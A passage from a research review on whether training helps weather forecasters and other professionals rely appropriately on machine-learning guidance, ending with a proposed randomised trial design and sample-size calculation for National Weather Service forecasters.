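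The products have also changed since these experiments. The 2017 forecasters used a version of ProbSevere older than version 3. CIWRO (2025) describes a newer product, WoFS-PHI, that combines WoFS, ProbSevere and TORP into a single probability and updates it every five minutes. A forecaster who sees only the combined number cannot see when TORP and ProbSevere disagree. Testbed results for the separate products, or for guidance based on the original WoFS, may therefore not apply to WoFS-PHI or to a machine-learning emulator such as WoFSCast.

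## Does training reduce misplaced reliance in controlled experiments?

The testbed experiments could not separate the effect of a briefing from the effect of the product it described. A controlled experiment can separate them by giving all participants the same product and training only a random half. No published experiment appears to have done this with weather forecasters and machine-learning guidance.

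Controlled experiments on weather decisions have studied the guidance rather than the training. In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues had participants forecast wind speeds in a laboratory to see whether information about uncertainty improved their yes-or-no decisions. In *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use*, Short (2026) asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another whether a school should close because of expected snow. In one experiment the automated advice was wrong because snowfall is hard to predict, and in the other because of the algorithm itself.

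The evidence on training comes from online workers judging hotel reviews and road images, physicians diagnosing written cases, and volunteers forecasting political events, not from weather forecasters issuing warnings.

### Tutorials on the patterns a model uses

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, recruited 480 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. People are poor at this, but a simple model that adds up a weight for each word is right 86% of the time.

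The researchers randomly assigned 80 people to each of six groups. One group had no training. The others had a list of written guidelines, ten example reviews that the researchers selected in one of three ways, or guidelines and examples together. For each example, participants guessed first, then saw the true answer, the model's answer and the ten words that most influenced the model. "Chicago" counted as evidence of a fake, for instance, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city rather than particular places in it. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

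All five trained groups did better than the untrained one, but they scored only about 60% on a task where guessing would give 50%. The improvement was statistically significant for the guidelines and for randomly selected examples. Two algorithms for picking better examples did no better than random selection. About 90% of participants who had both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, compared with 74% across all the tutorials, but they did not score detectably higher.

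In another experiment with 480 people, the influential words stayed highlighted during the test. Training again raised accuracy, to about 70% with highlights from the simple model. Highlights from a more accurate deep-learning model helped people less, with or without training.

These results show that people can learn some of a model's patterns from a short lesson, but not that the lesson improves reliance. In both comparisons with an untrained group, participants never saw the model's predictions during the test, so they could not follow or reject them. The tutorials would also have prepared people poorly for doubting the model, since it happened to be right on all ten examples. Lai and colleagues thought that the tutorials had failed to establish the right level of trust, and recommended that future ones show a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. A ProbSevere session that consisted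 only of well-forecast storms would also leave out the model's weaknesses.

### Lessons on where a model is weak

Mozannar and colleagues, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), tested lessons of that kind on 150 online workers. The workers answered questions about short Wikipedia passages and could let a simulated AI answer any question for them. The AI was always right on some of eleven topics, such as films or soccer, and always wrong on the rest.

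The 50 workers in the teaching group began with nine practice questions, each from a different topic. After answering, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting questions that showed how far the lesson applied. They then wrote a rule in their own words, for example that the AI is good at soccer. During the test of 15 questions they could reread their rules but could not see what the AI would answer. The 50 workers in the control group had no lessons, but they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

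| | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions they left to the AI | 55% | 49% |

The lessons helped people recognise questions they could answer better than the AI, but the taught workers also left the AI more questions that it got wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. The AI alone scored 46.7 in this test, so workers who chose at random which questions to leave to it would have scored about 47 on those questions. The taught workers scored 50.7, a difference that chance could explain.

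The untaught workers had an advantage on these questions because they could see the AI's answer. They could reject it if it looked wrong, or press the button to save effort when it matched their own. A forecaster can also see the guidance, so her position is closer to theirs. The experiment compared workers who had lessons but couldn't see the answer with workers who saw the answer but had no lessons, so it cannot show how much lessons would have helped people who could also see the answer.

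Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote rules that matched the AI's real strengths and weaknesses. The others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or off topic. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall and the others 53.5, though careful people may be better at both writing rules and answering questions. Even workers with accurate rules often ignored them, and they scored 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, not much above chance. An instructor who has taught a failure mode should therefore check whether forecasters can state it correctly and whether they act on it when a case comes up.

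The same group built a more elaborate course for *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), based on the mistakes people make before any training. The researchers first recorded 25 people looking for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, with and without an AI's help. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar photographs on which people used the AI when they should have ignored it, or the reverse. A language model described each group in a phrase, such as an uncongested highway at night.

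Each lesson covered one group of photographs. Participants judged a photograph with the AI's answer on the screen, then learned whether they and the AI had been right. Next they saw a description of the group, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and advice on whether to use or ignore the AI for that group. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

All participants, including those without lessons, first read a fact sheet giving the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy by type of photograph, such as 90% with more than five traffic lights and 62% with one to four. The comparison therefore measures what practice adds to a written summary, and CIMSS's quick guide to ProbSevere is a similar summary. The researchers ran the experiment on the photographs and again on multiple-choice exam questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Each group had 50 people.

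| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice about when to use it, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after lessons and with on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

People who had the lessons got 5.4 percentage points more of the photographs right than those who had only the fact sheet, or about one more photograph in 20. The difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. The researchers suggest this was because the AI already scored 20 points higher than people working alone, and because its one-sentence explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which gave people a cue even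 without training.

It is not clear which part of the course helped on the photographs. Another group of 50 practised with feedback on examples from a rival algorithm but never saw the descriptions. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly above the untrained group. The researchers take this as a sign that the lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But 80.4% is too close to the course group's 82.6% to show that the descriptions mattered.

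The study doesn't report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. People pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs after the lessons, compared with 16.5% without them, so some of the gain may have come from using the AI more often. The study also doesn't report how many of those extra presses were correct.

### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

The best evidence from professionals comes from physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 of these physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes, between June and August 2025. The physicians could consult diagnostic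 recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual references. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on each was about 28 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

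Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The gap between the groups also overstates the harm from the errors. Nobody worked without the AI, and some of the 84.9% probably reflects help from good recommendations. A physician who ignored a bad recommendation would have missed that help and scored lower than the other group without relying on wrong advice.

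A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested on-screen cues instead of changes to the course. It gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. A random half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating, colour-coded like a traffic light and averaged from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Every physician already had AI training, so a cue about the particular case could still help after training.

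Forecasters have no comparable indicator light beside a tornado probability. One could be built to flag failures that leave a sign on the screen, such as poor velocity data, but it would miss any failures that the method used to build it missed.

### Training in probability

Two experiments trained people to forecast political events. Like weather forecasters, the participants had to assign probabilities to uncertain events, but neither experiment measured reliance on AI advice.

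In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), a randomly chosen group of volunteers took about 30 minutes of training in their second week, while the control group read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. The trained forecasters were then 0.56 standard deviations more accurate than the control group. If scores followed a normal curve, the average trained forecaster would have beaten about 71% of the untrained ones. Forecasters who saw the lesson as an animation did better than those who saw it as static pages.

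*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reanalysed an earlier forecasting tournament that had randomly assigned some volunteers to probability training. The module taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other common mistakes. Among new participants, 214 had the training and 199 did not. The trained forecasters wrote longer explanations and used more of the reasoning that the module taught, but their accuracy did not reliably improve.

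People can therefore learn to reason as a course recommends, and describe their reasoning in its terms, without making better forecasts. Forecasters who had changed in this way would score higher on a test that asked them to explain how they had weighed a tornado probability, whether or not their warnings had improved.

### What the training changed

| Training | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Telling right from wrong |
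|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials on a model's patterns (hotel reviews) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; accuracy without the model's verdict rose |
| Examples of strong and weak topics (passage questions) | More than in the untaught group | Not reported separately | Better on questions people kept, near chance on those they left to the AI |
| Practice with feedback and descriptions of weak spots (traffic lights, exam questions) | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Accuracy rose on one task of two |
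| 20 hours of AI literacy (physicians) | Persisted; no untrained group | Not shown | Not shown |
| Probability training (political forecasts) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown; accuracy rose in one study of two |

None of these experiments shows that training made people follow wrong advice less often without some loss elsewhere. The best result is for practice on selected cases with immediate feedback, which improved accuracy more than a written fact sheet did, but it comes from only one task. The evidence for tutorials and general courses is even weaker, because the researchers either had no untrained group or did not let participants choose whether to follow the advice.

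The table does not include every relevant study. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues instructed participants about automation bias in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied practice that includes automation failures, and Chiang and Yin studied literacy lessons for lay users in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). The table has no separate rows for warnings or rehearsed failures, but that should not count as evidence against them.

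### When caution only moves the errors

A course can reduce over-reliance simply by making people warier of the guidance. The forecaster in the earlier example disagreed with a product on 70 storms, of which the product was right on 40. Before any training, she was correct on 45. If a lecture on automation bias makes her more reluctant to switch to the product's answer but no better at telling good advice from bad, then in signal detection terms her d′ stays at 0.78 and her c rises, in this example from 0.14 to 0.64.

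| | Before the lecture | After the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the product when it is right (of 40) | 24 | 16 |
| Follows the product when it is wrong (of 30) | 9 | 5 |
| Correct calls (of 70) | 45 | 41 |

If an evaluator counted only the times she followed wrong advice, the lecture would appear to have nearly halved her over-reliance. But she also stopped following the product on 8 storms where it was right, and her decisions are worse overall. If the product had been right on only 30 of the 70 storms, her total would have stayed at 46 and the lecture would have done no harm.

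Caution of this kind can also come from experience. In the *Understanding algorithm aversion* experiment, people who received bad advice reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. A simulation built entirely from storms that ProbSevere got wrong could likewise teach forecasters to ignore it.

Changes to the display can also trade one error for another. Under selective prediction, a model withholds its output when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the equivalent of missed tornadoes.

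These experiments tend to favour caution because they include many errors, so that researchers have enough to study. The planted errors affected half of the physicians' cases, and the simulated AI was wrong on 8 of 15 questions. A person who became more suspicious of all advice would often do better in such a test, but might do worse at work if the advice there is usually right. Half of the advice was also wrong in the traffic-light trial with physicians, so a cue that only made them warier could have produced some of the 7.6-point gain.

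### Would forecasters respond in the same way?

Most participants in the training experiments were online workers with no special knowledge of the task, while forecasters are experts. Expertise only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

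| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists lost 37 points and the inexperienced ones lost 60. By analogy, a first-year forecaster may need training on wrong guidance more than a veteran does, though the veteran would still be quite vulnerable to it. However, forecasters don't take WDTD's ProbSevere lessons until their second or third year.

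Veterans may be more prone to the opposite mistake of adjusting guidance that they should leave alone. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024) describes meteorologists in Australia who had begun to base their public temperature forecasts mainly on automated guidance. They still tended to adjust it in extreme conditions, and believed that they were improving on it in extreme heat. That belief is hard to check without a record of how each adjustment affected the forecast's accuracy. A course for veterans would have to teach them when not to adjust the guidance.

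The relative accuracy of forecaster and product also affects what training can achieve. Lessons helped on the photographs, where people and the AI were about equally accurate, but not on the exam questions, where the AI was far more accurate. Forecasters' tornado warnings in 2018 scored somewhat better than ProbSevere version 2, so the two were close enough for each to correct some of the other's errors. In that respect, warning decisions resemble the photographs. The product is likely to have a larger advantage over a newcomer and to be less useful to someone who reads velocity data very well.

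The difference in time pressure is harder to allow for. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about three or four times what the I-SPIDA routine gives a forecaster to examine a storm. People spent only six to eight seconds on each photograph, but they saw the photographs one at a time. Nobody had to leave a case unfinished because another was becoming more dangerous, so no experiment tested whether people still apply what they learned in those conditions.

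The timings suggest that rules are better learned beforehand than read on the job. People took 5.9 seconds per photograph after the lessons, compared with 7.8 seconds without them. When the screen also displayed advice about using the AI, the time rose to 7.6 seconds and accuracy did not improve. On the exam questions, people who had the on-screen advice but no lessons took 29.5 seconds per question instead of 23.6 and scored about 5 points lower, though the evidence for that drop is weak. Forecasters issuing warnings have less time to read such advice than the participants did.

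The advice in these experiments was also simpler than a forecaster's guidance. The AI gave a verdict, such as a diagnosis or an answer to a question, and participants were taught to use it or ignore it. With the photographs, the AI also showed a confidence score, but participants still had to say only whether there was a traffic light. A 40% tornado probability isn't right or wrong for a single storm, so forecasters need a rule for how far to move their own estimates. In the earlier example of shallow storms, that rule would be to read 10% as about 28%. None of the experiments taught people to correct a probability for a type of case. The political forecasters learned a related skill, producing better probabilities of their own, but they could update their forecasts later, and a tornado warning leaves little time for that.

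Forecasters have an advantage over most of the participants because they eventually find out what many of their storms did. The workers who answered questions and judged photographs got no feedback during the tests. Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* reports three randomised experiments in which people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. A forecaster might likewise come to trust TORP because it agrees with her about obvious supercells, where she needs it least.

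Ordinary warning verification would not correct this, because it shows a forecaster whether her warning verified, but not whether the product had disagreed with her or which of them was right. Feedback on the guidance itself can reveal problems that no lesson would have listed. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* reports that Australian meteorologists found a bias in their automated forecasts, and an investigation traced it to third-party weather stations with wind sensors at non-standard heights. Readings from these stations had contaminated the analysis that developers used to calibrate the forecasts.

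The effects of years of use may matter most, but the experiments provide the least evidence about them. Online workers took the test within minutes of the lesson, while forecasters have to remember a failure mode for months until a storm triggers it. In the meantime, they see the product succeed, or at least not visibly fail, on hundreds of storms. The mammogram experiment used just ten correct suggestions to establish trust, and forecasters see many more than that in a quiet season.

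Drawing on research on memory, Lai and colleagues repeated the most important words at intervals within their ten examples. This worked no better than choosing examples at random, but the words were repeated only a few reviews apart, so the result is weak evidence about whether a refresher each spring would help forecasters.

Lessons can also go out of date or leave something out. In the passage experiment, taught workers scored 43 on the questions they left to the AI on two topics the lessons had not covered, compared with 51 on the topics they had studied, although there were too few questions on the uncovered topics to rule out chance. Forecasters face a similar problem when a product changes after their last lesson on it.

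## How could training be built into warning practice, and how could it be tested?

Weather Service forecasters already practise on archived storms, drill single tasks and review their warnings after an event. Instructors could use these sessions to show them machine-learning guidance that is sometimes wrong, which would be easier than building a new course. A trial with about 60 forecasters could be a first test of whether this improves warning decisions.

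### Simulations, drills and the workshop

Every forecast office has a Weather Event Simulator, which replays archived data (LaDue and Cohen, *Facilitating the Self-Directed Learning Efforts of Professional Meteorologists*, 2018). Offices have used it in formal courses for more than 20 years. *The Advanced Warning Operations Course (AWOC)*, by Ferree, Quoetone and Magsig, describes a 2004 course in which each forecaster worked through two simulated events. The instructors supplied four events, each with a guide, and the local training officer could use one of these or build one from a local storm.

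Simulations of local storms would suit training on machine-learning guidance, because the guidance has different weaknesses in different regions. A Nevada office could use a weak tornado that TORP missed, and an Oklahoma office could use a squall line on which TORP raised false alarms. The training officer's guide would have to state when the guidance went wrong, what on the screen showed it, and what to ask the forecaster at that point. Scoring the simulations would also help. They were the only part of the 2004 course without an exam.

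The flash-flood drills are much shorter. New forecasters do ten of them in about three hours, on an archived case in a cloud version of the simulator, according to the National Weather Service's *Radar & Applications Course* page. In each drill they watch a presentation on one task, do the task themselves and take a quiz. A drill averages about 18 minutes, which is long enough to practise one check on a product. Three more drills of that length would take less than an hour. One could have forecasters open the velocity display after a jump in TORP's probability, and another could have them step back through ProbSevere's outlines to see whether two storms had merged. A third could pair a low LightningCast probability with a satellite image of thick ice cloud.

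Colorado State University hosts Bikos, LaDue and Christian's *Data Fusion in Short-Term Severe Local Storm Forecasts and Warnings Exercise*, which builds on a section of the severe track. Forecasters spend an hour on a severe thunderstorm from June 2019 and have to weigh video of the storm together with the other available data. An instructor could add ProbSevere as another source and choose a storm on which it disagreed with the rest.

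In the primer for the five-day workshop in Norman, forecasters practise with the display settings they will use there. If those settings included ProbSevere, forecasters could learn where to find its inputs before they arrived. At the workshop, instructors could ask each group of three to name one storm on which it departed from the guidance and one on which it followed the guidance, and to explain both decisions. They should ask about both because forecasters who are asked only about departures may conclude that instructors reward overrides.

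The one-hour topic on humans in the warning process covers team communication and forecasters' health. Teaching a specific team habit there would be more useful than giving a general warning about automation bias. For example, a warning assistant who reports a jump in a storm's tornado probability could also say what the velocity display shows.

### Reviews after the event

An abstract from the National Weather Service's Storm of the Month webinars describes the atmospheric river that reached California on 14 December 2024, when the Monterey office issued the first tornado warning for San Francisco County. The presenters planned to review the event and show how a standard forecasting method could have been applied to it.

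Presenters naturally choose memorable storms. If they did the same when discussing machine-learning guidance, the audience would hear mostly about its notable successes and failures. A presenter could correct for this by listing every storm that crossed the area that day, including the many that produced no severe weather or flooding, with the highest probability the guidance gave each one.

Reviews within an office can change practice quickly. In October 2015 a storm system hit the Las Vegas area twice in ten days. After the first round, a local team gathered feedback from the staff and presented it to them, and the office made changes before the second. After a rare November tornado outbreak in another part of the country, several offices held a joint review within two weeks.

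Such reviews would be a good place to discuss guidance if the office had a record of what the guidance had shown, since hindsight would otherwise distort forecasters' memories of it. The software could save each product's values when a forecaster sends a warning, and after the event she could add her own estimate and her reason for following or overriding the product. She would also need to do this for a sample of storms on which she did not warn, or the record would contain no misses.

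LaDue and Cohen recommend keeping a journal of this kind. They cite a study in which students wrote a forecast discussion every other week, and certain aspects of their forecasts were significantly better in the weeks when they wrote one. Whether the benefit extends to experienced forecasters making warning decisions is unknown.

### Why rain gives better feedback than tornadoes

These reviews matter because experience alone does not make people experts. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that decision makers need immediate, accurate feedback, and that experience can provide it only when the task is predictable.

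Rain forecasts come close to meeting these conditions. Weather Service forecasters have given the public a probability of rain since 1965, and they find out within a day or two whether it rained. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded that forecasters can produce such probabilities reliably. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the agency's rain probabilities were relatively well calibrated but less good at separating wet days from dry ones.

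Forecasters' probabilities are not always well calibrated. In the winter of 1972–73, when forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, gave a 50% chance of precipitation, it fell 49% of the time, but when they gave 20%, it fell only 10% of the time (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*). These studies also don't prove that feedback produced the calibration. Murphy and Winkler attributed forecasters' better performance than people in other probability experiments to their knowledge of weather.

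Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In Denver, two forecasters gave a range of temperatures that they thought had a 50% chance of including the next high or low, and a wider range for 75%. The temperature fell inside the 50% ranges 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time. Two other forecasters gave the probability that the temperature would fall inside a range exactly 5°F wide. Their probabilities averaged 60%, but the temperature fell inside the range only 46% of the time, based on the counts in Murphy and Winkler (1973), *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*. With two people in each group, the gap could be due to the individuals as easily as to the method. Still, an instructor should not assume that a forecaster who is good at rain probabilities will be good at tornado probabilities.

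Tornadoes also give forecasters far fewer cases to learn from. The Monterey office's area has had 45 documented tornadoes since 1950, or about six a decade. A forecaster there could expect about 18 over a 30-year career, and she would be on duty for about four of them if she worked 40 of the 168 hours in each week.

Even in a busier area, a forecaster sees too few cases to judge her own probabilities. If she is perfectly calibrated and gives a 30% chance of rain 200 times, it will rain on between 48 and 72 of those occasions about 95% of the time, so a large bias would show up. But if she gives ten storms a 30% chance of a tornado, anything from one to six tornadoes would be unsurprising. She could not tell from her own record whether 30% should have been 15% or 50%, and unreported tornadoes would make the record even less reliable.

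Simulations can supply some of the missing experience. A Monterey forecaster could work ten tornadic storms in one afternoon, more than she is likely to work in her whole career. But because instructors choose the storms, tornadoes would be much more common than in real life, and she could learn to expect them too often. Instructors should tell her how often tornadoes really occur when they give her the results.

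Research on expertise also suggests what to practise. LaDue and Cohen summarise work by Pliske, Crandall and Klein (2004), who found that the most expert forecasters pictured weather processes vividly, recognised patterns well, revised their mental models as a situation changed and used information sources flexibly. Only two of the military forecasters in that study had reached this level, and both had considerable experience. A forecaster who knows which source to consult for a given storm is already doing something close to appropriate reliance. This skill is hard to learn from a list of limitations. In LaDue's research, early-career forecasters learned fastest when experienced colleagues often talked them through interesting cases. An office could use such conversations to teach forecasters about guidance, provided the experienced colleagues' understanding of the product is up to date.

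### Staffing, turnover and new versions

Forecasters need time away from their shifts to train. Before the 2004 course, the agency's workshops on warning decisions usually had room for only one person from each office per year, who then gave seminars to colleagues. Ferree and colleagues report that, because of shift schedules, these seminars covered only a small part of the material and reached only a small part of the staff. Online lessons solved much of that problem, but they do not replace a simulation that someone has to prepare and lead.

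Even half an hour of drills a year for the agency's roughly 2,000 forecasters would take 1,000 hours of staff time, so the drills would be easier to justify if they replaced something. The Weather Service was revising the warning fundamentals topic in its first course in 2026, which would be a convenient time to replace an older exercise with one that includes ProbSevere.

New forecasters also arrive throughout the year, so the first course now has several start dates. Some would wait months for an annual session on guidance, and those who attended would forget part of it without practice. A few short drills before each severe-weather season would probably suit both groups better than one long lesson.

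Machine-learning products may soon change faster than the training that covers them. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that a weather model usually takes about a year to move from research into operations, and they expect AI tools to shorten development considerably. They also worry that experts will lose their know-how, and recommend stress tests of model failures and regular exposure to operational work. They are mainly concerned with the scientists who build forecasting systems, but their advice applies at least as well to forecasters who use the results under pressure.

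Instructors could limit the rewriting by keeping lasting skills separate from details that change between model versions. The way to recognise bad velocity data will be the same next year, but the threshold at which ProbSevere is most skilful may change. Details like that threshold belong on a dated page that the developers update with each version. Simulations need updating too. If an archived storm still displays version 2's probabilities, forecasters will practise on failures that version 3 may have fixed and never see the new ones. Someone has to rerun the current model on the archived data, then check that the storm still illustrates the lesson described in the guide.

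### How the hurricane center introduced AI guidance

The National Hurricane Center introduced new AI models in stages during 2025, according to WFSU's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). The center and its partners verified and tested the models before forecasters used any of them for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the season, they began to use the models as guidance alongside their existing tools. The center evaluated systems from Google DeepMind and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, among others.

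That season included Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm that hit Jamaica. The AI models identified its likely track and intensity earlier than some traditional guidance did, but the center's forecasters cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from one storm. A warning office needs the same caution after a product's first major success.

An office could follow the same order with a new version of ProbSevere or TORP. For the first few months, forecasters would record its probabilities and compare them with outcomes in their own area, and they would use it in decisions only after discussing the results. The hurricane center, however, is a single office whose forecasters have days to watch a storm and can check each forecast against its later position. The Weather Service would need to coordinate 122 offices, many of which would see no tornado during the trial and would have to pool their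 results with neighbours. The account of the hurricane center's approach also comes from the agency and does not describe any training, so we cannot tell from it whether the staged approach improved forecasters' reliance on the models.

### A trial with two versions of the lesson

The Weather Service could test its training with tools it already has. Ferree and colleagues planned to use the simulator to measure how forecasters' performance changed after the 2004 course. Murphy and Winkler had shown that forecasters would take part in an experiment during ordinary shifts. In the winter of 1972–73, nine forecasters in Great Falls and six in Seattle gave a probability of precipitation, looked at statistical guidance and then gave a second probability.

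On average, the forecasters moved about 20% of the way towards the guidance, a weight of advice of 0.2. They moved almost the same distance in both cities, although the guidance was slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle. They may have had good reason to move little, because they had already looked at everything else. The study included no training, but its design could measure the effect of training if the researchers gave different lessons to different forecasters.

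The trial could recruit from the Warning Operations Course. Taking one forecaster per office would keep members of the two groups from comparing notes. A computer would assign each at random to one of two lessons:

- **Current lesson.** The existing ProbSevere lesson, plus a few ordinary archived storms to make it as long as the other.
- **Lesson with failures and feedback.** The same lesson, plus storms on which the product went wrong and others on which it looked doubtful but was right. After each decision, the forecaster learns what the storm did and which evidence should have settled the matter.

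The current lesson includes extra storms because, without them, an improvement might come only from more practice. Including storms on which doubtful guidance was right helps keep forecasters from overriding such guidance every time.

Everyone would then work through a simulation containing 20 storms on which the product and a good forecaster would disagree, with the product wrong on ten of them and right on the other ten. Researchers could find these storms by asking a panel of experienced forecasters to judge archived cases without the product. The simulation would then not have to stop to ask each participant for a first opinion. The 20 storms would be mixed with ordinary ones, and participants would not know how often the product was wrong.

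The main result would be the share of the ten cases with wrong guidance in which the forecaster correctly overrode the product. In some of these cases the product should give a high probability to a harmless storm, and in others a low probability to a dangerous one. If all were of the first kind, a forecaster could do well just by warning less often. The researchers would repeat the simulation about six months later with 20 different storms. Half of the participants would get one set first and half the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning or forgetting. Afterwards, the forecasters who had taken the current lesson could take the new one.

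### How many forecasters would it take?

Suppose forecasters with the current lesson correctly override wrong guidance 70% of the time, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 85%. They choose the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

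The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If every decision came from a different person, the trial would need 118 forecasters per group. If each forecaster made ten decisions, it would need more than the 12 per group that dividing by ten gives, because one person's decisions resemble each other. For example, someone who reads velocity data well will tend to get most of the ten right.

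The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 if each forecaster is right every time or wrong every time. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the 118 by:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That gives about 224 decisions, or 23 forecasters per group. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the answer depends on it heavily:

| Intraclass correlation | Forecasters per group, 10 decisions each | Forecasters per group, 20 decisions each |
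|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 40 |

If forecasters differ a lot from one another, doubling the number of storms hardly helps, so the trial needs more forecasters. A small pilot would give better estimates of the correlation and the 70% figure.

Some participants will leave or be on shift during the second simulation. If one in five drops out, the trial should start with 29 per group, or 58 in all. The lesson and two simulations would take each participant about six hours, for a total of roughly 350 hours of staff time. That is about a third of the time needed to give every forecaster half an hour of extra training.

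A bad lesson could still pass a trial of this size if the researchers counted only correct overrides. The lecture on automation bias in the earlier example would have come close to the target, at 83%, but it cut the share of correct guidance that the forecaster followed from 60% to 40%. With 23 forecasters per group, the researchers would probably notice a drop that large but could easily miss a smaller one. With the same power and correlation, they would need 32 per group to rule out a drop of more than 15 points from 60%, and 72 to rule out a drop of more than 10. An agency that cares about missed tornadoes as much as false alarms should plan for the larger groups.

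If half of the 15-point gain has faded by the six-month follow-up, the trial would need about 100 forecasters per group to detect what remains. With 23 per group, finding no difference would not mean that the training's effect had disappeared. The Weather Service could run the trial with successive classes and combine the results, as long as the simulator kept the same version of the product, but later classes might be using a newer version at work.
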